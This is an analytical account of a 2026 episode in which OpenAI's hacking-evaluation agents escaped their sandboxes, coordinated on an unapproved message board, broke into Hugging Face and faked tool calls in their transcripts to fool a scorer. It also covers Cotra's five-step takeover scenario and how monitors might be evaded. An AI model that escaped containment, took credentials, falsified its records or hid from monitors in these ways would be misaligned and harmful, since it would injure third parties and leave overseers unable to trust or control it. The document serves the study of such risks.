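# Alarmed readings of the OpenAI and Hugging Face reports: Cotra, Mowshowitz, Alexander and their critics

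## The hack and the two reports of 26 August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents for hacking ability when the agents got out of their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human had directed them to do so. OpenAI published a technical report on the episode on 26 August. On the same day, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, published an independent report. Much of the debate about the reports took place in September. It concerned AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining decisive power over humanity against its will, and how much anyone can infer about it from one accident that did limited damage.

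### Agents, training runs and ExploitGym

An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself. It gets an instruction and a computer, writes out some reasoning, runs a command, reads the result and repeats these steps for hours, or for days if its budget is large enough. Researchers call the written reasoning the chain of thought. People can read it afterwards, and most of what is known about the agents' aims in July comes from it.

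Developers produce such models in training runs. The relevant kind here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a very large number of tasks, a program grades each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make whatever earned a high grade more likely. An attempt that scores well by cheating therefore makes cheating more likely, unless the developer notices and repairs the task. An evaluation also uses tasks and a grader, but it only measures what the model can do and doesn't change the model.

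A hacking evaluation measures how well a model finds and uses weaknesses in software. According to its technical report, OpenAI runs these tests before release to decide which safeguards a model needs. It switches off some of its usual safeguards during the tests, because it can't learn much about a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. OpenAI relied for protection on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep an agent's commands from affecting anything outside them.

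The agents' test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each one presents a piece of software with a particular flaw, which the agent has to use to reach a hidden piece of data called a flag. An automatic scorer decides whether the agent passed. Some of the tasks are broken because the flaw is real but gives no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share of such tasks at 30 to 40 percent, according to the METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's count is lower. None of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. OpenAI's version of the scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it. This may explain the gap, since a task that was impossible under the rules could still have passing answers on record.

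These tasks mattered because a persistent agent that cannot finish one, but still has budget, eventually runs out of legitimate approaches and can only cheat. Wijk and colleagues also pointed out that ExploitGym's tasks concern existing software packages, so a stuck agent tends to look for other versions of the package or for instructions online, which led the agents to the one shared server they could reach. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack, 93 percent came from the 198 that no model had solved, more than four times their share of the test.

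### From a note in May to the restart of 7 July

The shared server ran a program called Artifactory, which OpenAI used to distribute software packages to agents without internet access. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this and began to write their own. Over the following weeks the notes grew into what is now called the message board, an unapproved channel where agents left each other requests, findings and files.

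By 26 May some agents had also used the server to reach the internet. On the same day, other agents created a repository on Hugging Face by a different route, using login credentials that the site's users had accidentally made public. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack. One of its teams had seen an agent on the board in late May, but the people who handled the later security incident did not understand what the board was.

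In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. Their traffic grew until the server went down late on 4 July. OpenAI's security staff opened an incident on 5 July, found the unauthorized administrator access, took the server offline and built a new one. The rebuild unintentionally wiped the message board too. OpenAI resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July, launching tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with budgets that let them run for days.

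Most of the agents that caused the trouble ran on a single unreleased research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary post published with the technical report, introduced the name Internal Model 1, or IM1. (Wijk and colleagues use HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model".) IM1 is about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI trained IM1 for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things, and never planned to release it. Wijk and colleagues attribute roughly 95 percent of the activity in the attack to IM1 and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. IM1 was in training during the same weeks that the first message board and the improvised internet access existed, so the agents that rebuilt both in July were repeating something that had already come up in training.

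### The attack, 8 to 13 July

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. That evening an agent named PHASEONE10841, which had an impossible task, started a new message board by posting a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it. They divided up work, gave each other assignments and sometimes called themselves a "swarm".

Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have passed any task by submitting the right one. But some had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether an agent had obtained its flag through the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check. Most of what the agents did next, including joint projects to tamper with the records of their own actions, was an attempt to get past a check that did not exist, and OpenAI noted that it did not improve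 their scores.

On 9 July the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. They did not compromise Modal's own platform. On 10 July one agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face user credentials exposed publicly and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent extracted internal secrets from Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on one of the company's production machines, which serve customers, and hundreds of agents joined in. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from that machine to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computer clusters.

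OpenAI reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that Hugging Face uses to process datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories, read some private data and collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. One agent drafted a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never went into the product.

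In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as looking for test solutions in Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues, who read the chains of thought, concluded that the agents already had answers and mostly hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs, from which they could learn how the scorer worked. The agents were still trying to cheat, but in a way less directly tied to any one agent's task.

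The same investigation found that about 1,200 agents took part in the message board between 8 and 13 July and left more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. People who want to play the episode down can fairly say that the 1,200 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. It is more worrying that over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined it, though some perhaps only briefly.

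At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running all at once, including every important coordinator that the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but could not determine which one. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

### Disclosure

Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, for TIME, that the company had by then reported the matter to the police. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a worried customer asking whether its own data was safe.

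OpenAI became alarmed on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, because of separate activity by agents that had broken into its own research systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face recognized two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced after the break-in to its systems. OpenAI published its admission on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of IM1.

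For eleven days, from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July until the alarm, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing there. Safety researchers call a worse version of this a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run on a company's computers without its knowledge or control. The label does not fit the attack on Hugging Face well, because OpenAI had launched these agents itself and could end their runs. It is harder to decide whether the label fits the break-in at OpenAI.

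Booth reported that observers saw the hack as the first real-world instance of a loss-of-control scenario. In the strict sense, loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. The July hack fell short of that, since Hugging Face locked the agents out and OpenAI shut the runs down once it had noticed them. In its August post, OpenAI uses the term in a sense closer to the strict one, for something that models of this ability could cause. Writers who call the hack a loss of control usually use the term more loosely, to mean that nobody in charge knew about or had approved what was happening.

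At the end of July, Hugging Face published its own account, which Fortune (2026) described as a 23-page report, and OpenAI added that it had never intended the unreleased model for the public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Meta had both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

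### The two reports

OpenAI's technical report is 38 pages long, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026), and lists no individual authors. It covers events from the first notes to 20 July, draws lessons for security and model training, and sets out a plan of action. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote the other report, which is longer than 40 pages. It has a narrower scope, covering how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. The three spent six days at OpenAI and worked from the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their chains of thought. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates the investigation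 covered, supplied the data and could redact non-public information. In a summary published the next day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) added that the three had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and had no mandate to confirm its contents.

The two reports therefore overlap less than their shared date suggests. Readers depend on OpenAI for the sequence of the break-in and for anything about training. For the agents' reasoning and the numbers on the message board, they have outsiders who examined what AI tools picked out of the raw material, since nobody could read so much text in six days. Press coverage tended to treat the reports as a pair. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered both for Fortune on the day, and Kahn (2026), the magazine's AI editor,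 led his newsletter with them on 1 September.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI described a security incident in July, but by late August it was describing misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. The summary post names four patterns of misalignment.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating the measure instead of doing the task. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found an agent whose task was to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and earned a high reward, so training reinforced this behavior. In one training run that contributed to IM1, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

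The second pattern is that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible. They were more likely to end up on the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. OpenAI wants agents to persist because long and difficult work depends on it. But its training had given them little reason to stop and report that a task was broken, and OpenAI now plans to reward them for doing so.

OpenAI also reports unauthorized communication. It trains its models to cooperate through an official tool when a task calls for it, and it believes this habit carried over into settings where the tool was switched off. In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to each other, rose sharply.

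Fourth, agents adopted goals from one another. One agent about to run unauthorized code at Hugging Face had written in its chain of thought that it should not harm real systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and went ahead. But some agents refused. A few left the board after calling the activity there unethical, and one took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

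OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", a term for an incident that reveals a serious danger while the damage is still limited. The phrase was already in use in July, but it carries more weight coming from the company whose agents were responsible. In the calmer technical report, published the same day, OpenAI attributed the behavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" in an outlier scenario: impossible tasks, long-running persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew them off course. It added that its production safeguards, which were off during the test, would have made a large difference. In later preliminary experiments, agents working under the production set-up attacked outside systems less than one percent as often.

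The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a confluence that rare would be a weak warning about anything else. OpenAI's own evidence also counts against the rarity. The message board, the unapproved internet access and the probing had all appeared in training by May, and the charts for IM1's training show the worrying kinds of behavior increasing. The figure for the safeguards supports the calmer reading better than the claim of rarity does, but it applies to products for customers, and this attack came out of research.

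### What OpenAI added in September

Further disclosures came in September, some because outsiders had found the evidence first. On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a nearly inactive German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 16 September CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that, according to researchers who had reviewed the activity, OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and searched the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI's August report had mentioned that agents used other people's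 credentials in May, but not that they searched the site itself for vulnerabilities.

OpenAI also added to its running page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It wrote that it had first seen the hack mainly as a security issue but now attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The attack on Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported that the company had notified dozens of third parties about activity by its models during training and evaluation. The cases ranged from agents getting past access controls to what OpenAI calls "agent spam", posts on other people's websites that somebody then has to clean up. On 25 September OpenAI added that agents had sent some of its training and evaluation data to outside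 services before the new safeguards were in place. Its review of past activity was still under way, so the commentators who wrote in late August and early September had an incomplete count.

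## Ajeya Cotra: more than halfway to an AI takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, went well beyond their joint report in a post on her blog a few days later. She works at METR on how people might lose control of advanced AI, and previously led the technical AI safety program at the funder now called Coefficient Giving. She was speaking for herself, not for METR or her co-authors. She wrote that, compared with the cheating by AI agents that researchers knew of six months earlier, the hack felt like it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

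On 30 August, after questions from readers, she added an account of how a takeover might happen. She defended her view in *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), an interview of more than two hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

### Five surprises

Cotra wrote that she began the investigation with a fundamentally wrong idea of what had happened, and she listed five things she had misjudged.

Cotra had expected very few agents. OpenAI's first statement mentioned more than one model, so she supposed that a few agents had left their sandboxes separately, or that a single agent had started some helpers. She told Patel that the investigators had thought there might be three. There turned out to be about 1,200 on the message board. The investigators learned the full extent only on their third visit to OpenAI's offices, after a check showed that their earlier transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of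 the agents on the board.

She had also discounted press reports that agents were "leaving notes". She thought this was a garbled reference to the summaries an agent writes for itself during a long task, or meant that agents occasionally came across each other's files. In fact, the agents had several channels for communicating with each other. Besides the main message board, there was another that had started five hours earlier and attracted fewer agents, and two more ran on the same package server. Agents also communicated in at least two places on the open internet, one of them Hugging Face itself. The agents worked out rules as they went. An agent could put a hold on an action or veto it, and shared resources had owners who decided who could use them. Wijk and colleagues found that on 13 July, after one agent had impersonated another by mistake, agents began signing important messages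 cryptographically. At least 19 of them adopted the system, though one trusted a signature without checking it.

The agents were trying to fool a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make. Cotra, like most people, had assumed that they were after the answers. Trying to fool the check led them into much larger projects than stealing an answer key would have. They built solvable versions of the impossible tasks and tried to get OpenAI's systems to load them, collected information about the scorer, and looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments for this work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to that agent.

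The investigators thought the group had reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, but said they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined, and the investigators never saw them get a modified task loaded.

The fourth surprise was what Cotra called "peer altruism". An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so anything it learned about the scorer at that point could help only other agents. Some agents nevertheless left behind small programs that sent information about the scorer to the board, at the risk of spoiling their own submissions. Others volunteered to shut down the software they were meant to attack, to find out whether a modified version would replace it. If no modified version did, the volunteer had almost certainly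 failed its task.

Some of these agents needed persuading. One still had a large budget and hesitated until others pressed it to go ahead. It wrote in its chain of thought: "Our own utility may be already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent named KAM1196A asked for two more hours to work on its own task. A coordinator urged it to keep its promise, saying the result would save hundreds of others, and the agent complied. But agent 49903, which had thought of these experiments, backed out when its turn came because it estimated a more than 10 percent risk of sabotaging its run.

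Many of the volunteers believed they were giving up almost nothing, so "sacrifice" is too strong a word for their cases. Agents that had seen a flag found with the group's shortcut called themselves "poisoned", since they expected the scorer to fail them even if they later found a legitimate solution. Recruiters also looked for agents with little budget left. Cotra accepted in the interview that the altruism had limits, and said agents would take a loss only when the benefit to the rest was large. She was more concerned with the results. An agent working alone could not have run these experiments, because it would no longer have been there to read the findings.

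The last surprise came on the second-to-last day of the investigation. Agents had developed a way to make their transcripts show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because their automated search missed some cases. At least 20 percent of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

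All the fakes the investigators found were small and fairly obvious tests. They saw no agent use a large number of them to achieve anything further, and no agent succeed in changing the record of something it had already done, although many wanted to. They could not rule out more skilful faking that left no trace, or success after 13 July, when the period they examined ended. In their chains of thought, which they did not try to disguise, the agents openly discussed what they were about to fake. Whenever an agent gave a reason for tampering, it was to get past the automatic scorer, but any person who later read the transcript would have seen the same false record.

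### What "more than 50%" measures

Cotra judges the July hack to be more than halfway from the cheating known in early 2026 to an AI takeover that begins with the takeover of an AI company. This is an estimate of distance, not probability. Someone could agree with her and still think a takeover is unlikely, for instance because the remaining part is much harder or because people will now intervene.

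Cotra started from the typical reward hacking of that time, which is fairly well documented. A single agent would edit the tests for its own code so that they passed, or open an answer file it had no permission to read. Cotra told Patel that this kind of cheating took minutes. The most ambitious cases METR had described took hours. In one, a model under evaluation accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then tried several ways of hacking into METR to restore it. The July agents kept at their projects for about five days, and Cotra thought some of the projects would have needed weeks.

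She compared the two on the scale of the activity, cooperation between agents, the ambition and time horizon of their illicit goals, and deceptiveness. METR had material for such comparisons. It had a record of 44 cases in which leading companies' agents had gone against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, includes a chart that plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it did to avoid detection.

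A chart like that can rank incidents, and the July hack would rank very high. It can't supply a percentage, because nobody has observed a takeover, so the far end of the scale is a guess. The ranking also depends on which dimensions are chosen. Cotra's four concern what agents attempt and how they go about it. If one adds the ability to hold on against people trying to stop them, July looks much less advanced, since Hugging Face locked the agents out two days after they got into its production systems. Of the four, deceptiveness has the weakest evidence, because the faking was experimental and aimed at a program. Cotra's comparison supports the claim that the hack was a large step beyond earlier cases. As her words "feels like" indicate, "more than 50%" is her impression of the step's size after reading the transcripts.

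### From a hidden deployment to hard power

On 30 August, Cotra added an explanation of how an incident like July's could lead to a takeover in five steps, starting with a rogue deployment.

1. Agents establish a covert rogue deployment inside an AI company and keep it running. In the interview Cotra imagined 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents using a small fraction of the company's computing power. The July agents had some of the necessary abilities. They got out of their sandboxes, organized themselves for days without OpenAI noticing, and kept a foothold at Hugging Face that, by that company's account, would have survived if staff had only deleted parts of it. But OpenAI had launched all of them, each with a task and a budget. Cotra does not think that they had the permissions to start new agents between 7 and 13 July. She assumes that later agents will get such permissions, and that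 they will take care to hide from people.

2. The deployment draws newer and more capable models into the swarm and compromises the company's security and monitoring. There is a partial precedent for the recruitment. Wijk and colleagues noticed that a later set of agents rediscovered the July message board and adopted its signatures, and Cotra understood from OpenAI's report that agents running on a different model had built on the earlier group's work by 19 July. The faked tool calls are a crude precedent for interfering with monitoring. Cotra also supposes that a swarm might corrupt the training data of new models to make them loyal to it. Nothing she cites from July resembles that.

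3. The stronger models protect and enlarge the deployment, while the company keeps supplying computing power and training their successors. For this to work, nobody can find the deployment for months, or else nobody can remove it. OpenAI did fail to recognize the message board for what it was in May and June. On the other hand, the agents that later gained control of part of its research systems made so much noise that staff soon shut them down.

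4. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI agents, until the swarm controls its operations and the development of future AI. AI companies are already delegating a good deal. METR's summary of its findings from early 2026 describes agents doing significant engineering work inside them. It is an assumption that the compromised agents would end up in charge of the whole company, rather than working alongside many other agents and people who might catch them. The hack offers no evidence either way.

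5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, and the swarm uses their dependence to seize hard power, meaning control of weapons and other physical force. Cotra told Patel that countries may eventually need AI generals and drone armies controlled by AI to remain competitive. This is a prediction about military policy, and the events of July have no bearing on it.

Cotra gives no probability for any of the steps and mostly writes that they "could" or "may" happen. The steps depend on one another, which helps her argument because the next step would be easier for a deployment that had already recruited better models. It also hurts her argument, because if the company discovered the deployment early and removed it, none of the later steps would happen.

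Cotra sees the danger inside AI companies because they have the computing power and the newest models. Patel worried more than she did about agents surviving outside, on poorly protected computers across the internet. Cotra agreed that this could happen, but argued that agents outside would have to scrape together their own computing power, while agents inside could benefit from every advance the company made.

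The crucial question is how long a deployment could stay hidden, and here Cotra draws on her experience as an investigator. The AI agents that read the transcripts for her and her colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case, an attacking agent had disguised a malicious code change at Hugging Face as innocuous, and the Sol agent that summarized the episode did not make the deception clear. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too concerning, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators found no sign that Sol was lying to them, but they wrote that they might not have noticed if it had been.

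Cotra argues that sabotage would be hard to tell from the mistakes these tools already make. An investigator who found an odd error would put it down to sloppiness and move on, particularly in a company where everything was speeding up. This is a good argument that an investigation could miss something, but it is less convincing as evidence that a growing deployment could escape all notice for months, because a company also has records of its computing use and staff who complain when systems behave strangely. OpenAI's outage on 4 July came to light that way, before anyone had read a transcript.

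For its May 2026 report, a METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, which corresponded to a model's chain of thought. An agent that has to plan in readable text would therefore find it very hard to evade monitors that read it. Cotra told Patel that this protection would disappear if future agents stopped reasoning in English, because investigators would have to ask another AI what had happened and could not check the answer.

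### The six-month forecast

Cotra gave a date only for the first step. She wrote that frontier agents (those running on the most capable models) will likely be able to establish a covert and persistent rogue deployment within six months, which means by about the end of February 2027. She did not predict that any agent will have done so by then, let alone that a takeover will have followed. Some early readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months and objected that most ways of achieving one would not exist so soon.

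In the interview she was less definite about when the period starts. She said a rogue deployment might already be possible, depending on how well a company protects itself. If it isn't possible yet, she thought it "quite likely" to become so within six months unless security improves dramatically.

The forecast goes a little further than METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's summary, agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months".

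Cotra's employer had reached a similar view before the hack, so she was not extrapolating from it alone. This is hardly independent support, though, since she works on the same questions there. According to the May findings, agents were good at long software projects whose results are easy to check, but significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a covert deployment would need. The July agents showed great technical skill, but little in the transcripts suggests that they had become stealthy.

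It will be hard to tell in March whether the forecast was right, because the public would not hear of a hidden deployment that succeeded, and agents might have been capable of one even if none is found. Staged attempts like the one at Anthropic would be a better test, if companies allowed them and let METR publish the results.

Her expectation of rapid progress has received some support since. A small team spent 11 weeks on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the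 earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed by the finding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of better AI systems, less than a year away. METR was less alarmed about the danger at the time of the hack. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it thought they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

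In Cotra's argument, faster progress mostly affects the middle steps of the list, where new models strengthen a deployment and the company delegates more work. Faster progress would bring those steps sooner if they happen at all, but it is not evidence that agents would try to take them. Cotra told Patel that her worry does not depend on a very fast pace, because a deployment could wait for better models, though a slower pace would give people more chances to find it.

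### Does one jump predict another?

Cotra wrote that "another jump like this" in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could give agents a strong motive to maintain a rogue deployment. The cheating of early 2026 and the hack are only two observations, which is thin evidence for a trend. The hack is also the most severe incident OpenAI has found, so treating it as typical of July 2026 would be a mistake.

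Part of the jump came from the way OpenAI ran the test, with impossible tasks, long budgets and a server that all the agents shared. Without these conditions, a single agent with the same inclinations would have looked much more like the cheats of the previous winter. Cotra partly agrees. She thinks the impossible tasks mattered more than the test's focus on hacking, but accepts that agents given another kind of impossible task might never have found the message board.

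But the behavior also appeared outside ExploitGym. Cotra pointed to a case in OpenAI's own account in which an agent that could not do a biology task, because a tool was missing or broken, also broke out of its containment and cheated. Wijk and colleagues added that agents from other companies had also set up improvised message boards. The obvious way to separate the causes would be to rerun IM1 with different impossible tasks in a much more secure setting. But OpenAI has encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers, which Cotra regards as a natural reaction and a loss to science.

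Cotra's warning about fixing cheating is a better reason than extrapolation to fear another jump. She said that punishing agents whenever a monitor catches them cheating can reward the cheating it misses, so that training produces agents that still cheat and have learned to conceal it. That would be a jump in deceptiveness, the quality the July agents had least of, and it could happen without any great advance in ability. She would rather developers removed the tasks that encourage hacking and kept their monitors separate from the process that assigns rewards. If OpenAI and its rivals do this well, the next incident could be milder than July's, but Cotra presented these measures as a minimum and doubted that they would be enough.

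### Passing a test and seeking power

Most of what the agents did makes sense as an attempt to pass a test. Training had rewarded persistence and, in some cases, cheating, and OpenAI then gave the agents tasks they could pass only by cheating. Their ultimate motive is disputed, but this explanation doesn't require a desire for power, and Cotra does not claim that the July agents had one. The Frontier Risk Report had likewise found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

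Cotra answers that an agent can have reasons to gain power without valuing it for its own sake. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Access, resources and freedom of action are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals tend to seek them. She found signs of it in July. Agents worked hard to improve their internet connection and described it in their chains of thought as a general capability that might help the group. Many that joined the attack on Hugging Face had no specific plan for what they would find there, but thought that it might be useful or would help the others.

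She applied the same reasoning to a rogue deployment. If agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered a way to launch new agents with no budget limit and no monitoring, they could set those agents to work full time on better ways to cheat. Cotra thought that if any agent had found an easy way to do this in July, it would probably have posted it to the message board, and the group would probably have used it.

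That is plausible, and it makes the start of a rogue deployment easier to imagine than a desire to rule would. The later steps are harder to explain this way, because an agent that wants to pass ExploitGym has no evident use for a government, and its interest in the test ends with its run. Cotra called it very plausible that a deployment would develop over time, with ideas spreading among its agents much as they did on the message board, until its task became perpetuating and improving itself. The July transcripts cover less than a week of activity by agents that were constantly counting their remaining budgets, so they provide little evidence about what such a group would want after six months.

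Patel also asked why the agents cared so much about doing well in an evaluation, where a high score could bring them no reward. Cotra replied that a model that made an effort only during training would be useless as a product, and its developer would discard it. Training produces a general tendency to try hard, which carries over to situations where nothing is at stake. She also argued that training could not have reinforced the whole plan, since the agents had never carried out a multi-day attack on Hugging Face during training. They must have combined learned habits with a more general ability to plan. Critics object to describing software in such human terms, but Cotra defends them as the most compact way to predict what the agents will do.

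The agents' indifference to people counts most strongly against the idea that they were after control. Cotra called it one of the most comforting aspects of the hack. The investigators searched 1,200 transcripts for any thought of alerting a human and found about half a dozen cases. None of those agents alerted anyone, and one reasoned that there was no user to notify. When an agent proposed emailing researchers to ask for access to their private data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. The agents hardly ever considered how people might react to them, although they deflected scrutiny when it was directly in their way, as with the disguised code change.

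Cotra thinks this indifference is fragile. The same models give advice about relationships and write poetry, so they understand people well enough. They got the idea for their projects from the ExploitGym paper, which describes an automatic check. If they had read that people review transcripts for cheating, as METR's staff do, she expects they would have tried just as hard to fool those people. They could have watched the staff's messages for signs of suspicion and kept their own traffic low. She doesn't think this would have been obviously harder than what they did.

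Nobody has tested that claim. METR found that agents were weak at stealth, so they might not have done it well, but their experiments with transcripts suggest that they would have tried. This would be among the most useful of Cotra's claims about the agents to check, because it needs no prediction about future models. A developer could give current agents impossible tasks, tell some that a program will review their work and others that a person will, and compare what they do.

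### Why she thinks it may be the last clear warning

Cotra called the hack a major warning shot and told Patel that it might be the clearest one anyone ever gets for loss of control, because the July agents combined considerable ability with almost no caution. They pursued a goal over several days and got deep into another company's systems, but they wrote their plans in plain view and ignored the people who might stop them. Agents that did more damage and paid more attention to people might leave much less evidence.

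The public also heard of it partly by luck. The agents attacked an outside company, which they did not need to do, and that company reported the break-in before anyone knew who was responsible. Cotra said that no authority requires AI companies in general to track and report such incidents, so a rogue deployment that stayed inside one company might never become known.

A lack of later warnings would not confirm this part of her argument, because better security and better training could explain it equally well. More evidence did surface in September, when outsiders found thousands of posts by OpenAI's agents on a public wiki and learned of earlier probing at Hugging Face. Those agents had left plenty of traces, as the July ones did, but her prediction is about agents that have learned to care whether people are watching. Outside investigators will be able to test it only if companies let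 them examine incidents that harmed no one outside the company.

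## Dwarkesh Patel: the break-in at OpenAI that outsiders did not examine

An incident of that kind had already happened in July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems after the attack on Hugging Face. The METR and Redwood investigators did not study it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out this gap in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast on the last weekend of August. He had spent three days with the two reports, and he retold them as one story in plain English. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* called the essay widely read and brought its main argument to a larger audience.

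### Three "civilizations"

Patel divides the events into three "civilizations" of agents, each growing out of what the previous one left behind. Some readers disliked the word, but the division is useful because the evidence is much stronger for some of the three than for others.

The first civilization ran from May to the outage of 4 July. Nearly everything Patel says about it comes from OpenAI's technical report, since Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the package server was rebuilt. The second attacked Hugging Face between 7 and 12 July. Both reports cover it, but the quotations that make the essay vivid, such as those showing the agents' delight at finding each other, come from the outside investigators. The essay's most alarming conclusion concerns the third civilization, from 13 July on, for which the evidence is thinnest. Patel had only OpenAI's brief account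 and one remark by Wijk and colleagues that later agents had rediscovered the message board.

The two handovers were quite different, although the word "civilization" also suggests a continuous tradition. The first message board had been wiped, so the second group inherited only the habits that IM1 had picked up in training. According to OpenAI, some agents in the third group found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator rights over the package server.

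This bears on whether smarter models could manipulate the training of their successors, which Patel later called the crux of the matter. In July, a habit passed from one group to the next through training, but by accident. Neither report describes an agent trying to shape what a later model would learn.

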